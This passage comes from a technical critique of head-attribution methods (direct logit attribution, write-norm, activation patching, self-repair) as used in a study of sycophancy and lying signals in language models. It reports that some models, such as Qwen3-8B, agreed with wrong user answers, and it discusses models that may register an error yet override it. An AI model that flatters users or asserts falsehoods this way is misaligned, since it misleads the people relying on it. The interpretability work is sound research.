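The Google DeepMind team did the full patching. For each athlete, they picked a random athlete from a different sport, patched each head and MLP along its direct path to the output, and measured the change in the logit difference between the first athlete's sport and the second's. Only a fairly small number of components had a meaningful effect. For longer paths, from an earlier component through one head to the logits, the team notes that freezing the normalisation scale makes every step linear, so DLA can approximate the patching with less compute.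 They used this approximation to iterate quickly.

The equivalence holds only for the strictly direct route, and not for the version in the indirect-object study, which lets the MLPs respond.

### Write-norm has no logits in it

Pandey scores a head with

$$\lVert W_O^{h}(\bar{v}_h^+ - \bar{v}_h^-)\rVert$$

where $\bar{v}_h^+$ is the mean, over the positive prompts, of the attention-weighted value vector that the head passes to its output matrix at the last position. Because that matrix is linear, this is the same as the length of the difference between the head's mean write vectors. Pandey calls it "the write-norm form of direct logit attribution". The name is loose. The formula contains no unembedding matrix, no answer tokens and no final normalisation, so it can't attribute anything to a logit.

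There is a connection, but it runs in only one direction. With a common scale $\sigma$ and fixed answer tokens, the signed difference is $\frac{1}{\sigma}\, d\cdot(\bar{w}_h^+ - \bar{w}_h^-)$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$\lvert\bar{s}_h^+ - \bar{s}_h^-\rvert \le \frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\sigma}\,\lVert\bar{w}_h^+ - \bar{w}_h^-\rVert$$

A head with a small write-norm therefore has a small DLA difference. A head with a large write-norm may have a large DLA difference or, like B, none. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a difference vector pointing in a random direction would give a DLA difference whose size is, on average, about a sixtieth of the bound. Real heads don't write in random directions, but this gives a rough idea of how loose the bound is.

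Even the bound requires both conditions. With unequal scales, head C has a DLA difference of 1 and a write-norm of 0. The answer tokens must stay fixed because write-norm averages the vectors before taking the norm. In the indirect-object task, the correct answer is "Mary" in one prompt and some other name in the next, and a name-copying head writes a different vector for each. Averaging these vectors over many names removes most of the name-specific signal, while averaging DLA scores keeps it because each prompt's score uses its own *d*.

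Elsewhere, Pandey describes the score as a head activation difference and a first-order attribution. The first description fits well. The usual first-order method, attribution patching, multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient of the logit difference. This estimates the change's effect on the answer, including its effect through later layers. If the gradient is taken only along the direct route, with the scale held fixed, it equals $d/\sigma$ and the result is the signed DLA difference. Write-norm uses the change but not the gradient, so it contains no information about whether the change matters to the output.

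Still, write-norm is better suited than DLA to the hypothesis Pandey wants to test. If a model registers that the user is wrong and agrees anyway, the heads that register the error might work like B, writing a signal for later layers without changing the answer's logits. DLA would score them near zero, as it did the S-Inhibition Heads. Write-norm would find them without needing a list of words that count as agreeing. But it would also find heads that write long vectors no later component uses, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of head.

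### Noise makes every head look active

A length can't be negative, so random errors in a write-norm don't cancel out. Let $\delta_i = w_{h,i}^+ - w_{h,i}^-$ be the difference between the head's write vectors on pair *i*. Over all possible pairs it has a true mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The average over *n* independent pairs is $\bar{\delta} = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a sampling error with mean zero, so

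$$\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + 2\,\mu\cdot\varepsilon + \lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

The middle term is zero on average. The last one isn't, because it adds up the squared errors in all dimensions. The variance of an average is the variance of one observation divided by *n*, and the sum of the variances over dimensions is the trace of $\Sigma$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}$$

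With $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) = 20$ and 200 pairs, the extra term is 0.1, so a head whose output doesn't depend on the condition scores about $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. With 50 pairs, it would score about 0.63. A steadier head with a real difference of 0.3 and a trace of 1 would score about 0.31 with 200 pairs, slightly below the first head's score with the same number of pairs.

The signed DLA difference has no such bias, since its errors fall on both sides of the true value. The absolute difference does, but the bias is usually much smaller because it comes from noise along the direction *d* only, rather than in every dimension the head can write to.

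The bias probably has little effect on the very top of a ranking based on 200 pairs, because noise contributes as much as the real effect only when the typical spread from pair to pair is about 14 times the size of the effect ($\sqrt{200}$). It affects heads in the middle and at the bottom more, along with the correlations that Pandey computes over all heads in a model. The bias is also hardest to spot in those correlations. A head that writes long, variable vectors probably does so for both sycophancy prompts and true-or-false questions, so noise raises the scores of the same heads in both grids, even if the prompts have no question in common. Comparing one half of the prompts with the other doesn't reveal the bias either. Pandey reports a correlation of 0.87 between such halves on Qwen2.5-32B, but a noise level that belongs to the head would also repeat from half to half.

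The bias is easy to correct. The researcher can estimate $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ from the same pairs and subtract $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n$ from the squared length. Alternatively, they can split the pairs into two halves, average $\delta_i$ in each, and take the dot product of the two averages. The two halves have independent errors, so the expected result is exactly $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The result can be negative for a head with no effect, which is a useful warning. They can also repeatedly swap the positive and negative labels in a random selection of pairs and recompute the grid, to see what each head scores when the labels are random. Pandey's formula includes none of these corrections.

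### Gemma-3-27B

Write-norm depends on how long a head's vectors already are. In Gemma-3-27B, layer 0's outputs are so large that a 1% change in them counts as much as a complete change in another layer, so layer 0 dominates the ranking.

The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for lying had eight in common, 70.5 times the number expected from two random sets. The failure appeared only when Pandey compared the sycophancy and lying write vectors, which were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.06 over the top 20 heads.

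A different baseline explains most of the overlap. Gemma-3-27B has 32 heads in each of its 62 layers. If large outputs put both top-15 sets in layer 0, the sets are drawn from 32 heads rather than 1,984, and two random sets would share $15^2/32 \approx 7$ heads on average, close to the eight observed.

Layer-0 heads are also unlikely to detect a wrong answer, because they read only the token embeddings, before any other component has combined the question with its answer. The words in right and wrong answers shouldn't differ much when averaged over 200 trivia questions, so much of each layer-0 score may be sampling noise at 100 times the usual scale. Two independent noise vectors would be nearly perpendicular, as these were.

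Pandey also compared the two tasks' directions in the whole residual stream, and their cosine similarity was still 0.494. So Gemma-3-27B may well have a common signal for the two tasks, carried by heads that the ranking missed.

Gemma's own normalisation after attention is the right correction here. Other rescalings measure different quantities. Dividing a head's write-norm by the average length of its write vectors measures relative change, and can move heads that write almost nothing up the ranking. Dividing by the noise, $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n}$, measures how reliably a head distinguishes the conditions rather than how strongly.

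### What Pandey's prompts vary

The meaning of a difference score depends on what differs between the prompts. Pandey splits 400 questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset, evenly between sycophancy and lying, so each task has 200 prompt pairs and the two tasks share no questions. Each template below is wrapped in the model's own chat format.

| Task | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
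| Sycophancy | "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?" | The same, with the correct answer c |
| Factual lying | "Is the following true or false: 'q is w.'" | The same, with the correct answer c |
| Instructed lying | Calls the model a dishonest assistant and tells it to assert w | Calls it an honest assistant and asks for a truthful answer |

The template wording is identical only within each main task, although Pandey describes the templates as identical for both. Pandey's fourth task contrasts agreement and disagreement on contested matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

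In the first two rows, only the answer in the input changes. The positive set contains every prompt with a wrong answer, whether the model then agrees or objects. In the second row, the model is judging a statement, not lying. Pandey uses "lying" for an internal signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, without claiming intent. A head that scores high on both tasks therefore writes something different when the prompt contains a wrong answer. It might be detecting the error, or responding to something that tends to come with errors, such as an answer that fits less naturally with the words of the question.

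A third possibility is that the head only carries the model's upcoming reply. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with a wrong user 3.5% of the time, so we would expect about seven sycophantic replies to 200 wrong-answer prompts. The "sycophancy" score for Llama therefore compares wrong-answer prompts, which the model nearly always objects to, with right-answer prompts, which it presumably confirms. A head that carries the upcoming "No" would score as well as one that detects the mistake. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong answer in the held-out set. If it also confirms right answers, its reply is the same in both conditions and can't explain the difference between them. A high write-norm in Qwen3-8B is therefore better evidence that a head registers the error than a high write-norm in Llama-3.3-70B.

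The instructed-lying contrast is much less tightly controlled. Its two prompts differ in how they describe the assistant, in the task, and in whether they mention a candidate answer. A head that responds to any of these differences could score high.

To study sycophancy itself, a researcher could keep the wrong answer in the prompt and compare replies that give in with replies that don't. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) focus on cases in which a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and traced the signal for this change to a small set of heads in the middle layers. Those heads attended more to the user's expressions of doubt. OpenAI researchers also sample and compare several completions of the same text, some with an unwanted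 behaviour and some without, to find the internal features behind it. They use the difference in attribution as a proxy for causal relevance, then test the features separately by steering the model with them.

In one analysis of three models, Pandey splits prompts by whether the reply is honest or sycophantic. The analysis projects the whole residual stream at each layer, rather than the output of single heads, onto the vocabulary and measures the gap in log-odds between the two kinds of reply. In Gemma-2-2B the gap peaked at 20.1 around layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B it peaked at 6.6 and fell to 3.5, while in Llama-3.1-70B it was largest at the last layer, at 1.9. Pandey takes the earlier peak in the two smaller models as a sign that they first compute the right answer and then override it.

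The peak could equally be evidence against an override. If a model registered the error equally well before sycophantic and honest replies, the two groups should look alike in the middle layers and separate later. A large gap in the middle layers means that they already differ there. To show an override, one would need to track the sycophantic group alone and find that it first moves towards the right answer and then away from it.

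Splitting by reply also has a weakness. The model probably agrees with wrong answers more often on questions it can't answer correctly on its own, so the sycophantic group would contain harder questions. Comparing agreement and objection for both right and wrong answers would separate a head's response to the error from its contribution to the reply. This would require models that sometimes agree and sometimes object in both cases, which rules out Qwen3-8B and would be difficult with Llama-3.3-70B.

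### Keeping the sign

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, combines prompts while keeping both the logits and the sign. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the indirect-object study.) A function vector is a sum of average head outputs that can make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without examples in the prompt. Wang looked for the heads that contribute to such vectors in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

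Each prompt shows four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, for example A if the digits add up to more than 7, and then a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang scored each head by its contribution to the logit of the correct label minus its contribution to the logit of the other label, then subtracted the head's average score on prompts with the four examples' labels shuffled. The shuffled prompts contain the same numbers and letters but no longer show the rule, so the subtraction removes a head like C, which always favours the letter A. This is effectively a signed difference with the shuffled prompts as the negative set. Wang also shortlisted the heads with the largest absolute scores before the subtraction, giving 20 to 30 candidates for each combination of model and task.

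Wang then tested the candidates on pairs of prompts with the same final digits but different rules. For each pair, Wang intervened on the head's direct route to the answer and divided the effect by the total change from switching the rule. An average of +0.25 means that the head accounts for a quarter of the change. Dividing pair by pair stops a few prompts with large logits from dominating the average, but the ratio becomes unstable when the total change is small. Wang therefore kept only pairs with a change above 0.5, about half to 60% of them. The result describes heads on prompts where the model clearly responds to the rule.

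Heads with a statistically reliable ratio of at least +0.05 are writers, which support the correct label, and those at −0.05 or below are cancellers, which work against it. Across three models and two families of rules, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each task in which it qualified.

The heads played the same roles on 500 new prompts. In the smallest model, on the first family of rules, switching off the writers lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25, and switching off the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Switching off both groups changed almost nothing, so these 14 heads would have looked unimportant if tested only as a whole set. Switching off the cancellers also raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. With all heads on, the models were right only 55% to 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing,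 so the cancellers may partly reflect how badly such small models follow these rules.

Wang also checked which roles a ranking by size alone would recover, using the absolute effect of replacing a head's output with its average. On the first family of rules, the top 20 heads included 9 of 14 cancellers and 1 of 27 writers. On the second, they included 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers. The same ranking selected mostly heads that work against the correct answer in one task and mostly heads that promote it in the other, a difference the unsigned scores would not have shown.

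A head's role can also change between tasks. In the smallest model, switching off the six cancellers from the first family of rules lowered the correct word's logit by 1.56 on antonyms, so as a group they helped on that task. On country capitals, the same six still worked against the correct answer. If these heads had large unsigned scores on both the rule task and antonyms, they would look like a shared mechanism, even though they oppose the correct answer on the rule task and support it on antonyms.

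## Checking the scores by intervention

DLA and write-norm are both computed from activations recorded while a model runs normally. Neither measures a head's total effect, which a researcher can find only by changing the head's output and letting the later layers recompute.

### Heads that act through later heads

The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small affect the answer mainly through later heads. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla 70B. This Google DeepMind model is roughly 600 times the size of GPT-2 small and has 80 layers of 64 heads. It had to answer exam-style multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark by giving the letter A, B, C or D.

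They scored each head and MLP by its contribution to the correct letter's logit, minus its average contribution to all four letters. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect. They then replaced the output of each of these 45, one at a time, with its output on a second question with a different correct letter, and measured how much that letter's logit rose.

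Total effects tracked direct effects "only somewhat". Head L24 H18 had a large total effect, most of which came through later heads. It attends from the last position to the text of the correct answer and brings information about that answer to the last position. Later heads use this information in their queries to find the matching letter, which they copy into the output. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, but suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, or that mixing activations from two prompts might have side effects.

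This experiment could not have found an early head with no direct effect, because they patched only components with a large direct effect. They traced the earlier part of the circuit separately, by looking for the components that fed into the heads that pick the letter. They also patched all 45 components together, which recovered most of the model's accuracy. This doesn't show that the earlier heads are unimportant, because those heads had already influenced the 45 outputs in the run that supplied them.

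McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same gap in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in *The Hydra Effect*. When they removed whole attention layers, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

### Layers that make up for a missing head

McGrath and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a layer with a large direct effect is removed. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a method called resample ablation, and recorded how far the logit of the model's top answer fell.

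For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had reason to expect a drop at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose any input they took from the removed layer. But some later layers compensated. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect.

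Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response across prompts. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

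An attention layer contains many heads, so removing one is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead, and used ordinary text from the models' training data rather than factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

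For each head, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, across several model families. The amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it exceeded the direct effect lost by removing the head, so the model did better without it.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, whose divisor DLA holds fixed. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else can respond to its removal, the logit changes by

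$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\sigma$ is the divisor before the removal and $\sigma'$ the divisor after it. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the removal shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

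The divisor usually shrinks. For head L11H2 in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. On average across heads in many layers, this shrinkage made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as only a rough indication. So some apparent backup is a side effect of the intervention. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation, to freeze the normalisation while ablating, or to use path patching.

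Ablation is still useful for finding circuits despite self-repair. A few heads usually have far larger effects than the rest, so one of these heads will still stand out even if self-repair halves its measured effect. But which heads take the last few places in a top-K set can depend on how much later layers compensate when each one is ablated.

Redundancy can also be used to explain away a failed test. Mean-ablating the heads that Pandey identified as shared in Llama-3.1-70B changed the model's sycophancy no more than ablating random heads did, and Pandey attributes this to the kind of redundancy that McGrath and colleagues described. That may be right, but ablating heads that played no part in sycophancy would give the same result. One could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the direct contributions of later components grew after the ablation to replace what was lost.

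### Writes that later layers erase

A total effect smaller than the direct effect doesn't always mean that a backup took over. A later component may have been cancelling the head's contribution all along. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference and removing it costs only 0.3. Either of these could have happened:

| | Head's contribution | Later component, head present | Later component, head removed | Sum before | Sum after |
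|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Erasure | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The direct and total effects are the same in both rows, but the implications for the ranking differ. If the later component is a backup, the head supplies the answer in the intact model, and its DLA describes that fairly. If the later component erases what the head writes, most of the head's contribution never reaches the output, so its DLA is more than three times what it adds. The later component's contribution in the normal run shows which case applies.

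McGrath and colleagues saw both. When an attention layer contributed strongly to the answer, later MLPs subtracted from it, and when they removed the attention layer, those MLPs subtracted less. By layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from this reduced subtraction. Much of what they describe as self-repair in the later layers is therefore closer to the second row of the table than to other components taking over the removed layer's role.

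Rushing and Nanda traced the erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they removed head L30H8 and looked at the last MLP, which has 11,008 neurons. On over 40% of the selected tokens, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect, but it wasn't always the same neuron. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens. A researcher therefore can't correct DLA by finding the erasing neurons once and subtracting their contributions.

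One possible reason for a network to delete something it wrote is that the residual stream has limited room. An early head may write a vector that only the middle layers use, and a later component can then remove it to free the space. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) presents a case of such "memory management" around one head in a four-layer model, and warns that erasure can make DLA scores misleading. It recommends adding activation patching and testing on prompts with many different correct next tokens.

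Varying the correct token helps because a vector that a head writes for the middle layers to use may happen to point partly towards the unembedding row for "Mary". The head then gets a positive score on prompts where "Mary" is the answer. On prompts with other names, its score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average over many names is near zero.

This remedy is mostly unavailable for sycophancy, because the answers are always some form of "Yes" and "No". If a head's vector lines up by accident with the difference between those two tokens, the same misleading score recurs on every question, and a larger dataset only makes it look more reliable. Write-norm has a related problem, because it measures a vector when the head writes it and so counts it in full even if it is later erased.

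### Heads that oppose the answer

In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the name that the Name Mover Heads promote. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) named this behavior copy suppression. Rushing and Nanda describe it as a form of erasure by attention heads, since removing certain earlier heads makes the suppressing heads subtract less. This weaker suppression partly explains why ablating all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

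An opposing head's negative score depends partly on other heads, because without the positive heads it would have less to suppress and would score closer to zero. Determining its effect on the answer requires removing that head alone and checking whether the answer improves.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a set of heads whose removal helped. The study covers three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu selected heads by where they attend. This score differs from DLA and write-norm but has the same weakness, because it also comes from observing the model without changing it. One task has prompts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in", and heads score high if they attend to "Paris" from the end of the prompt.

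Mean-ablating the five top-scoring heads in Pythia 1B raised its accuracy on this task from 49.0% to 86.4%, while ablating five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Ablating any one of the top five alone also raised accuracy, by 13 to 23 points. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of any text, as many heads in these models do, and had qualified because they also attend more weakly to the city. When Xu excluded heads of this type and ablated the five highest-scoring heads that remained, accuracy fell by 16.2 points.

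The same fix failed in OLMo 1B, where excluding first-token heads left a set with no effect. The top five heads were also all first-token heads, but removing them one at a time showed that three supported the answer (by 6, 10 and 17 points), one opposed it (by 13) and one did nothing. Xu concludes that researchers should ablate heads individually, because neither the score nor a filter on head type shows whether a head supports or opposes the answer.

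Xu sorts the results for whole sets of heads into five outcomes. The changes in the last column are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Outcome | Criterion | Example, with random heads for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect of any set tested, and at least three times the effect of random heads | Picking a later year, Pythia: −69 (random 0) |
| Secondary cause | Usually 10 points or more and three times random, but another set matters more | Indirect object, S-Inhibition set, Pythia: −33 (random −4) |
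| Correlate | The expected attention pattern, but little or no effect | Indirect object, name-mover set, Pythia: +7 (random +3) |
| Interferer | Removal improves the answer | City task, Pythia: +37 (random −8) |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of random | Next item in a series, OLMoE: −2 (random −21) |

For most of these comparisons, Xu drew ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected ones. These controls are the best part of the study, because removing almost any five heads from layer 0 hurts performance. On the next-item task in OLMo, for example, removing the selected heads lowered performance by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 on average. A comparison with random heads from the whole model would have made the selected set look far more important than it is.

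The labels are less certain than the thresholds suggest, because one ablation is not enough to show that a set of heads is a mere correlate. The name-mover set in Pythia counts as a correlate because the model did slightly better without it. But when Xu removed it together with the S-Inhibition set, accuracy on the indirect-object task fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for removing the S-Inhibition set alone, and the average logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47. The name-mover heads apparently mattered once the other set was gone, as self-repair predicts.

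The apparent effect of removing heads also depends on the measure. In OLMoE, removing the S-Inhibition set cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy unchanged, so those heads would have seemed irrelevant if only accuracy had been recorded.

Xu reports a baseline in which GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of indirect-object prompts, which is odd because Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. The two set-ups must differ in some way that matters, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. Xu's results also don't show how often heads with high DLA or write-norm are interferers.

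### How well write-norm predicts a head's effect

Pandey tested write-norm against patching, head by head, on three models. For the patching score, he or she is not named by pronoun here; Pandey patched each head's output from a correct-answer prompt into the run on a wrong-answer prompt and recorded the shift in the logit difference. Squaring the correlation between the two scores gives the share of variance they have in common. The ranges below come from the two correlations Pandey reports for each model.

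| Model | Prompt pairs | Correlation with write-norm | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.53–0.61 | 28–37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30 | 0.41–0.47 | 17–22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 150 | 0.56–0.59 | 31–35% |

Write-norm clearly contains some information about which heads matter, but a linear fit to it leaves between 63% and 83% of the variance in patching effects unexplained. These numbers don't support Pandey's claim that patching reproduces the write-norm ranking and so validates it.

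An argument about top-ranked heads depends more on agreement at the top than on a correlation over all heads. If both scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.57, only about a quarter of the top 3% of heads on one score would be in the top 3% on the other. Real head scores are much more skewed, so the actual overlap could be well above or below a quarter. Pandey could settle the question by reporting how many of the top write-norm heads are also top patching heads in the same task. Instead, Pandey compares the patching ranks for sycophancy with those for lying, and the two tasks share only 3 of their top 15 heads on Llama-3.1-8B.

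Noise may explain some of the disagreement. Thirty pairs is a small sample for estimating a patching effect, and random error in either score lowers the correlation. If patching scores from two halves of the prompts correlated at 0.7, and write-norms at 0.87 as they did in Qwen2.5-32B, even a perfect relationship would produce a measured correlation of only 0.78. But Llama's correlation was no higher than Gemma's, despite five times as many pairs, so noise is probably not the main reason. Write-norm is never negative, so if the patching scores kept their signs, heads with strong effects in opposite directions would also have lowered the correlation.

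A head can also have a high write-norm and a low patching effect without either score being wrong. If the model detects the error but then completely overrides that signal, the heads that detect the error may have little effect on the reply, which is what patching measured. Testing those heads requires measuring a different outcome, such as whether patching them changes the "this is wrong" signal in later layers. The logit difference is the right outcome for testing the separate claim that these heads control whether the model agrees.

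Pandey did not test heads individually in any model above 8 billion parameters. In models of 32 billion or more, he patched the shared heads only as a group, citing the compute needed for a full sweep, which the paper puts at more than 50 GPU-hours per model in one place and more than 100 in another. So nobody has shown that a head's write-norm predicts its individual effect in the 70B models, whose overlaps are among the most striking in the study.

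Limited compute is a weaker reason than it seems for not patching heads in the largest models. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) patched heads individually in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. They also used attribution patching, which doesn't need a separate run for each head. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with the measured effects, and the two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. The approximation may be less accurate on other tasks, but it would have given Pandey at least a first check on the largest models.

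The researchers mainly wanted to know whether heads whose outputs resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model needs. Models and human participants completed sequences with abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. For each head, the researchers measured how much its average output differed between each pair of eight patterns, and compared these differences with the same measurements from EEG recordings. This gave each head a "brain score", which they compared with its patching effect. Across 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077.

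Zeroing heads in order of each score gave a similar result. Zeroing heads ranked by patching effect lowered accuracy the most, by up to 42.6 points more than zeroing random heads. For brain-ranked heads, the largest difference from random was 12.8 points, and reaching it took zeroing about twice as many heads.

A brain score is very different from write-norm, and there was little reason to expect it to predict a head's effect on an answer. A third score in the same study is more like write-norm. It measures whether a head's output distinguishes the eight patterns in the same way when the prompt's language or answer format changes, much as write-norm measures whether an output distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. Removing heads in order of this score did more damage than removing them at random in all 17 models, but the largest excess loss was 20.7 points, about half that from the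 patching order. This suggests that heads carrying the relevant information matter more than average but are often not the heads on which the answer most depends.

Pinier and colleagues also test a claim about information separately from one about behaviour. In Llama-3.1-70B, some heads that attend to repeated symbols tended to have high pattern scores, so they might have supplied the pattern information to later heads. Removing 130 of them lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the later heads' outputs every time. The removed heads helped the model answer, but the later heads didn't need them to represent the pattern. The same kind of test would suit the heads that Pandey believes detect errors.

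### A procedure for checking a ranking

A reasonable check for one behaviour would go as follows.

1. Before patching, choose the outcome that matches the claim, the answer tokens, and a set of prompts that played no part in the ranking.
2. Estimate every head's total effect with attribution patching. Then patch individually the top-K heads, the next K below the cut, any other heads with large estimates, and a random sample from every layer. Patching only the top-K heads can reveal false positives but will miss an early head that the score overlooked.
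3. Measure each head's direct and total effects, and keep the signs. Where the two differ a lot, compare the later components' contributions before and after the patch to separate relays, backups and erasure.
4. Patch in both directions. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, removing one does nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both, removing one breaks the answer and restoring one does nothing.
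5. Compare the results with at least ten random sets of heads from the same layers, and with heads that write vectors of similar length. Pandey's norm-matched control matches the size of the heads' output matrices, which is not quite the same, but it still made a difference. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the shared heads moved the logit difference by 0.45, against 0.01 for ordinary random heads and 0.31 for the matched ones.
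6. As a placebo, replace each head's output with its output on another prompt from the same condition and with the same answer. The resulting shift shows how much of the effect comes from patching itself.

The researcher should drop the ranking if the top-K heads have no larger effects than the matched heads, or if the sample from below the cut repeatedly includes heads with effects as large as those above it. If the correlation between score and effect is low, the researcher should compare it with the correlation between patching effects measured on two halves of the prompts. If the two halves correlate at 0.9 but score and effect correlate at only 0.5, noise doesn't explain the low correlation, and the researcher should rank the heads by patching effect instead. If the top heads do have large effects but some support the answer and others oppose it, the researcher can keep the ranking but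 should separate the two groups in any later comparison between behaviours.

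## Ranking heads and testing the overlap between two behaviours

To compare two behaviours, a researcher ranks all the heads for each one and counts how many appear in the top K of both rankings. The researcher then compares this overlap with a null, meaning the overlaps that would arise if the two behaviours had no particular connection. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy and lying share 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected under Pandey's null.

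The two rankings should use different questions. If both tasks asked about the capital of Australia, a head that responds to "Canberra" could score highly on both for reasons unrelated to sycophancy or lying, and the same sampling errors would affect both rankings. Pandey therefore gives each task its own 200 questions. The prompts are still similar, since both templates quote a question with a proposed answer and ask the model whether the answer is right.

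### The choice of K

Pandey sets K to ⌈√N⌉, the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Each head in the first set has a K/N chance of also being in a random second set, so two random sets of K heads share K²/N heads on average. With K = √N this is exactly 1, and rounding up makes it slightly more.

The rule is convenient, but there is no obvious reason why the number of heads a behaviour uses should grow with the square root of the total. The rule selects 7.2% of the heads in Gemma-2-2B (15 of 208) and 1.4% of those in a 70B Llama model (72 of 5,120).

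The rule also puts a ceiling on the chance ratio. If two top-K sets share a fraction *f* of their heads, the ratio is

$$\frac{fK}{K^2/N} = \frac{fN}{K} \approx f\sqrt{N}$$

The overlap ratio is highest when the two sets are identical, where it equals N/K. This maximum is 13.9 for Gemma-2-2B and 71.1 for the 70B Llama models. Two sets that share only 14 of 72 heads in a 70B Llama model have a ratio of 13.8, about the same as two identical sets in Gemma-2-2B. For sycophancy and lying, Llama-3.1-70B's ratio of 56.3 is therefore not evidence of a closer link than Gemma-2-2B's 12.0, and Llama's two sets share a smaller fraction of their heads (79% against 87%).

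The highest possible ratio of observed to chance overlap also depends on K. For Gemma-3-27B, Pandey used K = 15, although the square-root rule would give 45 for its 1,984 heads. The smaller K raised the maximum ratio from 44 to 132, which allowed an overlap of eight heads out of 15 to reach 70.5 times chance.

The ratio is also easy to get wrong. Pandey's patching results for Llama-3.1-8B list an overlap of 3 out of 15 as 2.8 times chance. That model has 1,024 heads, so the ratio should be 13.7. The published ratio matches what you get with 208 heads, the number in Gemma-2-2B. The p-value listed with it, 0.001, is correct for 1,024 heads.

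### Shared fraction, Jaccard index and Spearman correlation

The shared fraction, the overlap divided by K, is the easiest of the usual measures to interpret. It ignores the order of the heads within each set and the size of their scores. It also treats a head ranked 16th, just outside the set, the same as one ranked 200th.

The Jaccard index divides the overlap by the number of different heads in the two sets combined. When both sets contain K heads, it equals

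$$J = \frac{\text{overlap}}{2K - \text{overlap}} = \frac{f}{2-f}$$

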